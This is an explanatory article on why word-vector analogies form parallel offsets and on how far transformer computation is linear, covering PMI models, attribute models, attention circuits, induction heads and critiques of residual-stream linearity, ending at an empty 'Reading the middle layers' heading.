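This gives the PMI formula for low-dimensional vectors, which Levy and Goldberg's argument doesn't cover. But the approximation is rough. Arora and colleagues say the error can be as large as the PMI itself, and larger than the gap between the best and second-best answers to an analogy question. They criticise earlier explanations for ignoring this. Their solution relies on the small number of dimensions. An offset with a few hundred coordinates has to fit thousands of context words at once, so much of the error averages out. That would also explain why reducing the number of dimensions often improves word vectors.

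Arora and colleagues' explanation assumes that word vectors point evenly in all directions, which keeps the normalising constant nearly the same for every topic. They found this to be roughly true of their own vectors. But Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that skip-gram's word vectors are packed into a narrow cone, pointing away from the context vectors. The cone's width depends on the ratio of real to random pairs in training.

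Korchinski and colleagues also object to the assumption that vectors are spread perfectly evenly. If they were, every direction would account for an equal share of the PMI table, but on Wikipedia text the shares vary widely. They also find it implausible that the shape of the space of meanings does not depend on relations such as gender. In a perfectly round space no direction is special, and one still has to assume the equal-ratio condition separately.

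### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive the condition instead of assuming it. In their model each word is a list of d attributes with two possible values, such as royal or common, female or male. Write the values as +1 and −1, with αᵢₘ for the value of attribute m in word i. The probability that two words occur together is

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × f₁ × f₂ × … × f_d

where the factor fₘ depends only on the two words' values of attribute m. In the simplest version, fₘ is 1 + sₘ if the values agree and 1 − sₘ if they differ, and sₘ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the attribute affects a word's company. The product form means that attributes act independently. Being female has the same effect on a royal word's neighbours as on a common one's, which is just what the equal-ratio condition requires.

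Take two attributes, royalty with a strength of 0.6 and gender with a strength of 0.2, and four equally common words. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance predicts. The full table of these ratios is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
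| king | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| queen | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

In the column for "man", the entry for "king" is 1.5 times the entry for "queen", and the entry for "man" is 1.5 times the entry for "woman". The two ratios are also equal to each other in every other column.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

PMI(i, j) = δ + γ₁ αᵢ₁ αⱼ₁ + … + γ_d αᵢ_d αⱼ_d

with γₘ = ½ log((1 + sₘ)/(1 − sₘ)) and a constant δ. In the example γ is 0.693 for royalty and 0.203 for gender, and δ is −0.243. For "king" and "queen" the formula gives −0.243 + 0.693 − 0.203 = 0.247, which is the logarithm of 1.28.

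The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions its rows span. In the formula, each attribute contributes at most one dimension and the constant adds one more, so the PMI table has rank at most d + 1. With 8 attributes there are 256 possible words, but their PMI table has rank at most 9. Korchinski and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when one value of an attribute is more common than the other.

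Word vectors that reproduce the table can use √γₘ αₘ as their coordinates. The constant δ is the same for every pair, so it has no effect on offsets, just like log k earlier. This gives:

- man = (−0.83, −0.45)
- woman = (−0.83, 0.45)
- king = (0.83, −0.45)
- queen = (0.83, 0.45)

Both "queen" − "king" and "woman" − "man" are (0, 0.90). They would be exactly equal whatever the strengths of the attributes, because each coordinate depends on only one attribute.

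### Why the logarithm helps

Without the logarithm the match breaks down. Multiplying out the two factors for a pair gives

1 + s₁ αᵢ₁ αⱼ₁ + s₂ αᵢ₂ αⱼ₂ + s₁s₂ (αᵢ₁ αᵢ₂)(αⱼ₁ αⱼ₂)

The last term requires a coordinate for the product of royalty and gender, which is +1 for "queen" and "man" and −1 for "king" and "woman". The offset from "king" to "queen" is now positive along this coordinate, while the offset from "man" to "woman" is negative. With the strengths above, the cosine between the two offsets falls from 1 to 0.25.

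Leaving out the weakest directions fixes this when there are only two attributes, but it can fail with three. If a third attribute has a strength of 0.5, its product with royalty has a strength of 0.3, which is more than gender's 0.2. Vectors limited to the strongest directions would then include the product before gender. Korchinski and colleagues show that raw ratios give nearly perfect analogies only if the attributes are weak and similar in strength, and the vectors have no more than d + 1 dimensions.

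They compared the two kinds of table on Wikipedia text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and Mikolov's analogy questions. Vectors from the logarithms were more accurate on average than vectors from the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew. This matches the model's prediction that the logarithm helps, but the support is indirect because the test doesn't show that real words have independent attributes.

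The model's vocabulary is unrealistic because it contains a word for every combination of attributes. To see how much this matters, Korchinski and colleagues took 12 attributes, which make 4,096 words, and kept a random 15% of the words, which removes more than 97% of the table. They also multiplied the remaining entries by random noise, and the analogies still worked well. In another version of the model, attributes can have a neutral value, as gender presumably does for "banana". The directions that support analogies stay the same in this version, apart from small corrections.

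The real offsets that Fournier and colleagues measured are much less parallel than the model's, which have a cosine of 1 without noise. Real attributes probably interact. For instance, "consort" may be more common near "queen" than the separate effects of royalty and gender would predict. Korchinski and colleagues note that their model leaves out hierarchical attributes and words with several meanings.

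### Analogies without the pairs that exemplify them

Korchinski and colleagues report that analogies persisted when Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) removed from the training text the co-occurrences of pairs that exemplify a relation, such as "man" with "woman" and "king" with "queen". This suggests that the analogies do not depend on texts mentioning the paired words together.

The attribute model explains why word vectors still encode gender after co-occurrences between pairs such as "king" and "queen" are removed. With d binary attributes, the co-occurrence table has 2^d rows and 2^d columns. Each word has one counterpart that differs from it only in gender, so removing these pairs changes one entry per row, or 256 of 65,536 entries when d = 8. The other entries in the row for "king" still reflect its gender, because "king" occurs with every male word more often than "queen"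 does.

Korchinski and colleagues compare the size of the change to the logarithmic table with the eigenvalues that belong to attributes, which measure how much each attribute contributes to the table. The change has a size of at most about √(2^d), while these eigenvalues grow in proportion to 2^d, so the change becomes negligible as d increases, provided the eigenvalues are distinct. In the two-attribute example, the change would not be negligible, because it affects 4 of the 16 entries. On the Wikipedia table, setting the entries for each relation's pairs to zero reduced analogy accuracy only slightly.

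### The order in which training finds the directions

The attribute model describes the table that word vectors approximate, but not how training gets there. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the equations for a simplified word2vec. They replaced the training objective with a polynomial that matches it for small dot products, gave each word one vector instead of two, and weighted the word pairs so that an error costs the same on each. Training then minimises the squared difference between the table of dot products and the table

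M*(i, j) = 2 (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

M* is close to PMI for most word pairs. If two words occur together twice as often as they would by chance, M* is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. But if they never occur together, M* is −2 and PMI is minus infinity.

One can break such a table down into eigenvectors, each of which assigns a score to every word in the vocabulary. The eigenvalue λ says how much of the table an eigenvector accounts for. The best n-dimensional word vectors use the n eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. From a small random start, training picks these up one at a time, beginning with the largest. The time for each is about

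(1/λ) log(λ/ε)

where ε is its strength at the start. With ε = 0.001, an eigenvector with λ = 10 takes 0.9 units of time and one with λ = 1 takes 6.9. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions. Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for starting vectors that already line up with the eigenvectors, and give a less rigorous argument that small random vectors soon do.

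They then compared the simplified model with ordinary word2vec on two billion words of Wikipedia, using 200 dimensions. In both, the three strongest directions corresponded to biography, government and geography, while the hundredth had no obvious meaning. Accuracy on the analogy questions was 68.0% for word2vec, 65.1% for the simplified model and 66.3% for vectors calculated directly from M*. The simplifications seem to preserve most of the structure needed for analogies.

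Vectors calculated from the PMI table by the same least-squares method reached only 8.4%. Most of their capacity went to fitting pairs that rarely or never occur together, where PMI has huge negative values. This qualifies the earlier result about logarithms, because in their Wikipedia test Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to every ratio before taking its logarithm, which keeps the values from going to minus infinity.

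The average offset for a relation combines a few of the strongest directions, none of which is simply gender or tense. For verb pairs such as "went" and "going", several of these directions relate to history or change over time. Individual offsets scatter around the average like random noise. Adding dimensions first captures more of the average offset, then mostly more noise. Analogy accuracy can still stay high because the extra dimensions also move competing words further from the right answer.

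This picture fits the modest agreement between offsets that Fournier and colleagues measured. The linear structure doesn't seem to depend on the details of word2vec. In *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, Ri (2023) found that a very simple objective of the same kind, which pulls together the vectors of words that often co-occur and pushes others apart, could compete with popular word-vector models on analogies.

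### Words with several meanings

A single list of attributes doesn't suit a word with several meanings, such as "bank", which still has only one vector. According to *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), in which Arora and colleagues extended their random-walk model, this vector is approximately a weighted sum

v_bank ≈ a v_finance + b v_river

where v_finance and v_river are the vectors that training would produce if each sense had its own spelling.

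This doesn't follow directly from the PMI formula. The probability of a context word near "bank" is a weighted average of its probabilities near the two senses, and the logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms. The paper instead changes the random-walk model slightly, so that one can infer a word's vector from the vectors of the words around it. In the modified model, a linear map takes the average vector of a word's surroundings to the vector of the word. If 80% of the uses of "bank" are financial, the average vector of its surroundings is 0.8 times the average for the financial sense plus 0.2 times the average for the river sense. A linear map preserves weighted sums, so the vector for "bank" is the same mixture of the two sense vectors.

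A vector can be written as a sum in many ways. For example, (3, 1) is both (1, 0) + (2, 1) and (2, 2) + (1, −1). Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to choose between the possibilities. This method looks for sums of the kind that Peng and colleagues describe, in which each word's vector is a weighted sum of a few vectors from a set shared by all words. An algorithm searches for the shared vectors and the weights together, trying to reconstruct all the word vectors as accurately as possible. A shared vector that helps to reconstruct "bank", "loan" and "mortgage" is a good candidate for the financial sense of "bank", and one that helps to reconstruct "bank", "shore" and "estuary" is a good candidate for the river sense. The set can contain more vectors than the space has dimensions, as in superposition. Because many words share each vector, the method recovers the topic a sense belongs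 to, and can't distinguish two senses of a word that occur in similar contexts.

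## What did Elhage and colleagues say in 2021 about linearity inside transformers?

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, showed that one can write much of a transformer's computation as sums and products of matrices, even though dozens of layers come between the embedding and the logits. In word2vec, by contrast, a vector goes straight into a dot product and a softmax. A transformer's layers exchange information only by adding vectors to the residual stream and multiplying it by matrices, and an attention head is a linear map once one holds its attention weights fixed. These facts follow from the architecture, so they hold even for a transformer with random weights. Elhage and colleagues did not try to show that a transformer represents concepts such as plural or French as directions.

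Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer a transformer's computation from its weights, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They started with very small models with no MLPs and at most two attention layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs.

### A running sum that every layer reads and writes

Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". They mean that the stream does no processing of its own, so whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it, and that layers access the stream through linear maps. In their terms, each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to the stream by multiplying its result by another matrix before adding it. ResNets, the image-recognition networks with the most similar design, apply a nonlinear activation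 function to the stream itself.

The stream is a sum, so it is linear in the layer outputs, but that doesn't make it linear in the text. Each layer applies a softmax or an activation function between reading from the stream and writing to it, so its output can depend on the tokens in a complicated way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the additive form schematic for this reason, but useful because many components contribute to one shared vector.

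The residual stream is a vector with thousands of coordinates, so it has room for many pieces of information. An attention head usually works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering. Space is still scarce because everything the MLPs pass on must also go through the stream. Each MLP usually has four neurons per stream dimension, so the MLPs in the first half of a 50-layer model have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the stream must hold information in superposition. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading a piece of information and writing its negative.

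### Virtual weights and arbitrary coordinates

Because each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, one can calculate how strongly an early layer feeds a much later one. Suppose the early layer writes to the stream with a matrix W_O and the later one reads from it with a matrix W_I. The connection between them is then the product W_I W_O, which Elhage and colleagues call the virtual weights.

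For example, if the stream has two dimensions, a neuron in layer 1 might add (2, 1) to it for each unit of activation, and a neuron in layer 9 might take the dot product of the stream with (1, −1). The virtual weight between them is 2 − 1 = 1, so each unit of activation in the early neuron directly raises the later neuron's input by 1. If the later neuron's input weights were (1, −2) instead, the virtual weight would be 0 and the early neuron would have no direct effect on it. The early neuron may still affect it indirectly, since the layers in between also read what layer 1 wrote.

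The same algebra shows that the stream has no privileged basis, which means that the model's design gives no single coordinate a special role. Let R be any rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity. Replace every writing matrix W_O with R W_O and every reading matrix W_I with W_I Rᵀ, and treat the embedding as a writing matrix and the unembedding as a reading one. The virtual weights are then

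W_I Rᵀ R W_O = W_I W_O

just as before. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the model computes the same function, although the coordinates of the stream have changed. So if a model stores plural as a direction, the algebra gives no reason to expect that direction to lie along one coordinate.

In practice, training does favour some coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values at some point during a test, which shouldn't happen if features lie in random directions. Similar outliers appeared in a model whose layer normalisation was modified to treat all directions alike, so they don't depend on the standard version's separate treatment of coordinates. Rotating the modified model's weights after training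 barely changed its performance, so it could work without the special coordinates.

The three researchers provisionally attributed the preference to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. A post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with evidence that small language models showed no such preference after training with plain stochastic gradient descent. The 2021 argument was therefore right about what the architecture requires, but that wasn't enough to predict what training would produce.

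### An attention head in one formula

Software usually stacks the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. If we cut that matrix into one block per head, the same calculation becomes a sum. With two heads, whose results are r₁ and r₂, the layer's output is

W_O¹ r₁ + W_O² r₂

Each head therefore adds its own term to the stream, independently of the other heads in its layer.

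To see what one of these terms contains, let x_j be the residual-stream vector at position j, and let A_ij be the attention weight that the head at position i gives to position j. The calculation has three steps:

- A matrix W_V turns each vector into a value vector, v_j = W_V x_j.
- The head averages the value vectors using the attention weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
- A matrix W_O turns the average into the head's output, h(x)_i = W_O r_i.

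Substituting each step into the next gives

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

For all positions together, Elhage and colleagues write this as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The symbol ⊗ is a tensor product. Here it means that A mixes the positions while W_O W_V transforms the vector at each position, and the order of the two operations makes no difference. The attention weights come from

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

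where the matrices W_Q and W_K produce the queries and keys. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models (2024)* also divides the scores by the square root of the head's dimension, but one can absorb this constant into the matrices.

In these formulas W_Q and W_K appear only as the product W_Qᵀ W_K, and W_O and W_V only as the product W_O W_V. The first product belongs to the QK circuit, which determines how much the head attends to each position. The second belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. Most of the paper's models had 12 heads of 64 dimensions and a 768-dimensional stream. In those models, W_O W_V is a 768 × 768 matrix with a rank of at most 64, because everything a head copies passes through 64 numbers.

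All the head's nonlinearity is in A, which depends on the text through a softmax. The matrix W_O W_V is the same for every text.

### A transformer with no layers

The simplest model in the paper has no layers at all. It looks up the embedding of the current token and multiplies it by the unembedding:

T = W_U W_E

The model can't use any earlier token, so it can at best predict the next token from the current one. Its logits should then approximate bigram log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities that one token follows another. If "Obama" follows "Barack" 80% of the time and "Hussein" follows it 4% of the time, then after "Barack" the logit for "Obama" should be higher than the logit for "Hussein" by log 20, or about 3.

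In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues liken this to Levy and Goldberg's finding that word2vec implicitly factorises a table of word associations. This is the paper's explicit link to the mathematics of word vectors. The similarity is close, because the model's probabilities follow the skip-gram formula, with the columns of W_E as the word vectors, the rows of W_U as the context vectors, and only the next token as context. The two models approximate different tables, since PMI leaves out how common the context word is, which a bigram log-likelihood includes. That difference cancels when we subtract one word's vector from another's.

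The earlier argument that equal ratios imply equal offsets therefore also applies to this model, if the model fits the table exactly. Here, though, the offsets may differ, but only by a component that raises every logit equally and so changes no probability. Elhage and colleagues didn't check whether their embeddings had such offsets.

In a model with layers, W_U W_E is still the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Other parts of the model also help predict the next token, and the direct path mostly fills in what they miss. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often represents bigrams that don't follow from general grammatical rules, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The layers also take the embeddings as input, so bigram statistics are only one influence on the embeddings.

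### Expanding a one-layer model into paths

Adding one attention layer gives a product of three factors: the embedding, the layer and the unembedding. The middle factor is the identity, which carries the stream forward unchanged, plus one term for each head. Multiplying out, as one would turn a(1 + b)c into ac + abc, gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E)

where Id is the identity and the superscript h labels a head. The first term is the direct path. Each of the others is a path from a token through one head to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting path expansion.

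Each head has two tables with a row and a column for every token. The full QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, gives an attention score for each pair of a current token and an earlier token. The full OV circuit, W_U W_O W_V W_E, gives the effect of attending to an earlier token on the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, which is too many for anyone to read, but every entry has a plain meaning.

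Together the tables describe patterns of three tokens, such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams, after Mikolov's skip-gram. Because the two tables are separate, a head can make a particular kind of mistake. Suppose one head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit has an entry of 2 for "keep" with "mind" and another 2 for "keep" with "bay". It then raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay" by 1 after either word. This makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their trained models. Another head could correct the mistake, but one head can't avoid it, because the effect of a token it attends to doesn't depend on which token it attends from.

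Most heads in these models used much of their capacity for copying, which means raising the logits of the token they attended to and of similar tokens. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads according to a summary measure based on eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues considered the measure good evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy.

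### Freezing the attention weights

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the OV circuit on its own, even though every prediction also depends on the QK circuit. In it, we run the model once, record all the attention weights, and then run it again using those weights instead of calculating new ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, with each token represented as a list of zeros with a single 1. Each token contributes a fixed list of amounts to the logits at a given position, and the contributions add up.

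A head with one-dimensional vectors makes the argument concrete. Let all four of its matrices equal 1, and let the inputs at two positions be 1 and 2. At the second position the query is 2 and the keys are 1 and 2, so the attention scores are 2 and 4. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.119 and 0.881, and the output is

0.119 × 1 + 0.881 × 2 = 1.881

If the inputs double to 2 and 4 while the attention weights stay frozen, the output also doubles, to 3.762. But the real head would recalculate its scores. Because the query and keys have both doubled, the scores quadruple to 8 and 16, almost all the weight goes to the second position, and the output is 3.999.

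Changing only one input can make a larger difference. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the scores become 6 and 4, so the first position now has the larger weight:

| Inputs | Output with frozen weights | Output with recalculated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
| 2 and 4 | 3.762 | 3.999 |
| 3 and 2 | 2.119 | 2.881 |

Raising the first input from 1 to 3 adds 1.000 to the real output but only 0.238 to the frozen one. Most of the effect comes from the change in where the head attends, which freezing removes.

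The frozen model gives the right output for the text used to record its attention weights. A different text requires new weights, which give a different linear function. Freezing can therefore show what each token contributed through the OV circuits in a given text, but not how the model would respond to a different token.

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, extended the method to activation functions and normalisation, and applied it to the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 model families. Golden wrote every operation as an input-dependent matrix A(x) multiplied by x, and reproduced a model's output vector for a given text with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. This precision is not evidence that the models are nearly linear, because even x³ can be written this way, as x² times x. If we freeze x² at its value for x = 2, we get 4x, which equals x³ at x = 2 but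 gives 12 instead of 27 at x = 3.

Leaving out the MLPs doesn't by itself make a transformer linear, because attention with recalculated weights can be as nonlinear as an MLP. Suppose a head attends to two positions, one with score z and value z and the other with score 0 and value 0. Softmax gives the first position a weight of σ(z), where σ is the logistic sigmoid, so the head outputs z σ(z). This is SiLU, an activation function that some MLPs use. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that a one-dimensional attention head can replace an MLP neuron if the neuron uses SiLU or a close approximation of ReLU or GELU. One can convert a whole transformer into an attention-only one this way, though the result has vastly more heads.

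### What a second layer adds

With frozen weights, an attention-only transformer of any depth is linear, because each layer is then a linear map and so is any sequence of linear maps. Path expansion of a two-layer model produces the earlier kinds of term and a new one, for paths through a head in each layer:

(A² A¹) ⊗ (W_U W_O² W_V² W_O¹ W_V¹ W_E)

The superscripts give the layer. Such a pair works like a single extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If one head attends to the subject of a clause and the other to the previous clause, together they can attend to the subject of the previous clause.

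In the two-layer model Elhage and colleagues studied closely, these virtual heads had little effect on performance. The important connection was through the attention scores, where the output of a first-layer head helped form the keys of second-layer heads. This connection made possible what they called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

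In a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, a first-layer head at "Sally" attends to the previous token and writes to the stream that it was "Aunt". A second-layer head at the later "Aunt" has a query that matches keys containing this information, so it attends to "Sally", and its OV circuit raises the logit for "Sally". The induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. A later correction to the paper reported that a software bug had hidden some connections, including two induction heads' reliance on another first-layer head, but the main mechanism still held.

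Frozen attention captures the copying of "Sally" but not the reason for it, and this limitation also applies to much larger models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls freezing attention patterns a standard approach and uses it to trace how features influence one another within a single prompt. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sally" to a prompt like the one above, the resulting graph had a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it didn't show why the relevant heads had attended to that word.

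To fill the gap, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, analyzed the attention scores before the softmax. A score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two positions' vectors when the other is fixed. If both vectors are sums of features, the score expands into a sum over pairs of features. At "Sally", one of the important features represented the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed it from the keys of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts.

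Even this doesn't fully explain the attention weights. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to a word because the other words' scores were low.

### What the framework leaves out

Elhage and colleagues also set aside layer normalisation. One can merge most of it into the neighbouring matrices, because subtracting the average and applying the learned scale and shift are fixed operations. The exception is dividing by the standard deviation, which changes with the input. This divisor is only one number per vector, so they treat it as changing the weight of all the paths that pass through that step. However, this makes it hard to compare paths that go through different layers.

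MLPs are a much larger omission. Elhage and colleagues couldn't "linearize through MLP layers" because of the GELU, but they could treat the steps before and after it as linear. If we again ignore normalisation, in a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP, the inputs to the MLP's neurons are linear in the tokens once the attention weights are frozen, and the neurons' activations affect the logits through the matrix W_U W_out. The remaining step, working out what each neuron responds to, proved difficult because most of the neurons had no clear interpretation. Deeper models add the problem of how one MLP affects the next.

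The MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. If the stream has d dimensions, each layer's four attention matrices have about d² entries each across all heads, for a total of 4d². The two MLP matrices have 4d² entries each, for a total of 8d². Elhage and colleagues add that they could explain less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with the MLPs.

### Algebra and concepts

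The framework does not require features to be directions. A transformer could store a quantity as a position on a curve, and its residual stream would still be an exact sum, its virtual weights would still be well defined, and its logits would still be linear in the tokens when attention is frozen. Finding out whether a trained model stores plural as a direction requires examining its vectors on singular and plural inputs.

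Elhage and colleagues regarded the residual stream as a sum of many contributions and preferred to trace each one through the weights, rather than study the stream directly as the logit lens does by applying the unembedding to it. They report that in slightly larger models some heads copied a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and verb forms. They also suggest that an eigenvector of an OV circuit might roughly separate two groups of tokens, such as male and female words, so that tokens in each group raise that group's logits and lower the other's. This resembles the gender direction in word vectors, but they offered the idea as a way to think about the matrices and did not measure whether such a direction existed.

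## Does adding layer outputs together make a transformer linear?

Adding layer outputs together does not make a transformer linear. The residual-stream vector at a late layer is exactly the sum of the embedding and every earlier layer's output, but each output is a nonlinear function of the stream's contents at that layer. If we change the stream at one layer, the later terms of the sum change too. John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues this in a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He was responding to a claim he often hears, that the logit lens and steering vectors are valid because the stream is linear. The note is only about the architecture and does not address whether trained models represent concepts as directions.

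### What happens to an added vector

Let h_ℓ be the vector that enters layer ℓ at some position, and let F_ℓ be the function that computes what the layer adds to it. For an attention layer F_ℓ also depends on the vectors at other positions, which we hold fixed here. Then

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

If we add v to h_ℓ, the vector after the layer changes by

Δ_{ℓ+1} = v + [F_ℓ(h_ℓ + v) − F_ℓ(h_ℓ)]

The first v comes through the residual connection. The bracket is the layer's response to v, and it is zero only if the layer's output stays the same. The next layer receives Δ_{ℓ+1} in place of v and adds a response of its own:

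Δ_{ℓ+2} = Δ_{ℓ+1} + [F_{ℓ+1}(h_{ℓ+1} + Δ_{ℓ+1}) − F_{ℓ+1}(h_{ℓ+1})]

If F_ℓ were a linear map, its bracket would equal F_ℓ(v), which is the same for every text and doubles when v doubles. One ReLU neuron is enough to break both properties. Suppose that the stream has two dimensions and the neuron computes x₁ − x₂, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds the result to the second coordinate:

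| Starting vector | Added vector | Change after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (4, 0) | (4, 3) |
| (1, 4) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Doubling the added vector triples the neuron's response, from 1 to 3. In the last row, the neuron stays off, so the vector that caused a response in the first row passes through unchanged.

Hewitt names the MLPs and normalisation as the main reasons v doesn't pass through a real transformer unchanged, with attention to other positions as a third. The effect is visible in *Chaos in reason* (2026), which tracked small perturbations of a token's vector through a language model. The perturbations grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to their starting size. This proportionality is normal for a smooth function and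 a small enough change, and it doesn't mean the model would respond the same way on a different text.

Larger changes show the nonlinearity more clearly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the vector after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changed while the vector stayed within one region, but changed sharply when it crossed into another. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), this resistance to small changes is stronger when more layers lie between the change and the measurement.

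### What the sum still guarantees

Hewitt also points out that the same kind of sum works for a network without residual connections. Its last vector is 0 times each earlier layer's output plus 1 times the last layer's output. If being a sum with fixed weights made a transformer deeply linear, every other neural network would be too.

He is right that the sum alone proves very little, but a weight of 1 on the early layers is different from a weight of 0. The difference shows up when v is small. Each layer's response is then approximately J v, where J is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. After two layers of a transformer the change is

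(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

where I is the identity matrix. Without residual connections only J₂J₁v would remain. So Elhage and colleagues can still claim that an early layer's output reaches a late layer directly as well as through the layers in between, and their virtual weights describe this direct connection.

Hewitt rejects the idea that layers read from the stream linearly, because starting with a matrix multiplication doesn't make a function any more linear. An MLP starts with one and can still approximate very complicated functions. Knowing the first matrix would help if it mapped some directions in the stream to zero, but an MLP's input matrix can have full rank, in which case there are no such directions. This argument is weaker for a single attention head. In the 768-dimensional models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head's query, key and value matrices have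 64 rows each, so together they respond to at most 192 dimensions. Setting normalisation aside, a vector orthogonal to all of these dimensions has no effect on that head, even though softmax is nonlinear.

He makes a similar objection to the idea of a linear write, partly because his formula for the MLP normalises its output. Some models do this, but those of Elhage and colleagues normalise only when a layer reads from the stream, so in their models an MLP's output is exactly linear in its neurons' activations.

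The sum also lets us calculate each term's exact contribution to the logits in a single run. Suppose the final normalisation divides by 2, and the dot product with the unembedding row for "crown" minus the row for "coat" is 1 for the embedding, 4 for an attention layer's output and −1 for an MLP's output. The logit for "crown" is then (1 + 4 − 1)/2 = 2 higher than the logit for "coat", with the attention layer contributing 2, the embedding 0.5 and the MLP −0.5. These contributions don't show what would happen without the attention layer. Deleting its term leaves a difference of 0, but if the model ran without that layer, the MLP would receive a different input and might produce a different output, and the divisor would also change.

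Hewitt accepts that the last step, from the final normalised vector to the logits, is linear. The logits can therefore vary in no more dimensions than the residual stream has, and he notes that researchers have used this limit to work out the dimension of proprietary models.

### Normalisation

Layer normalisation computes

LN(x) = G(x − mean(x))/s(x) + b

where s(x) is the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, G is a diagonal matrix of learned scales and b is a learned shift. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix C, which removes the component of x along (1, 1, …, 1). If the layer then multiplies the result by W, we get

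W LN(x) = (1/s(x)) W G C x + W b

Only the factor 1/s(x) depends on the input, so everything else folds into the weights. Elhage and colleagues note that an alternative, batch normalisation, would fold in completely because it uses a fixed estimate of the spread after training. They suggest training models with it for this reason. They also found that layer normalisation causes no trouble for the first attention layer, because that layer reads the embeddings directly and one can normalise the whole embedding table in advance.

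Elsewhere the changing factor lets one feature affect the reading of another. For example, the vector (2, −2, 0, 0) has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41, so normalising it gives (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) if we ignore the learned scales and shift. If a layer adds (0, 0, 2, −2), which is at right angles to the first vector, the standard deviation rises to 2 and the normalised vector is (1, −1, 1, −1). The first feature's reading falls by 29%, although the layer subtracted nothing from it. Adding (0, 0, 4, −4) instead gives (0.63, −0.63, 1.26, −1.26), so doubling the second feature raises its reading by only 26%. But the ratio between the two features stays correct, because both are divided by the same number.

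This matters more with depth. The post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports such growth in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. If the stream becomes ten times as long while an early layer's output stays the same, that output makes up only a tenth as much of the normalised vector. Later layers then receive a much weaker signal from it, even though the identity path has preserved it perfectly.

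### Reading the middle layers

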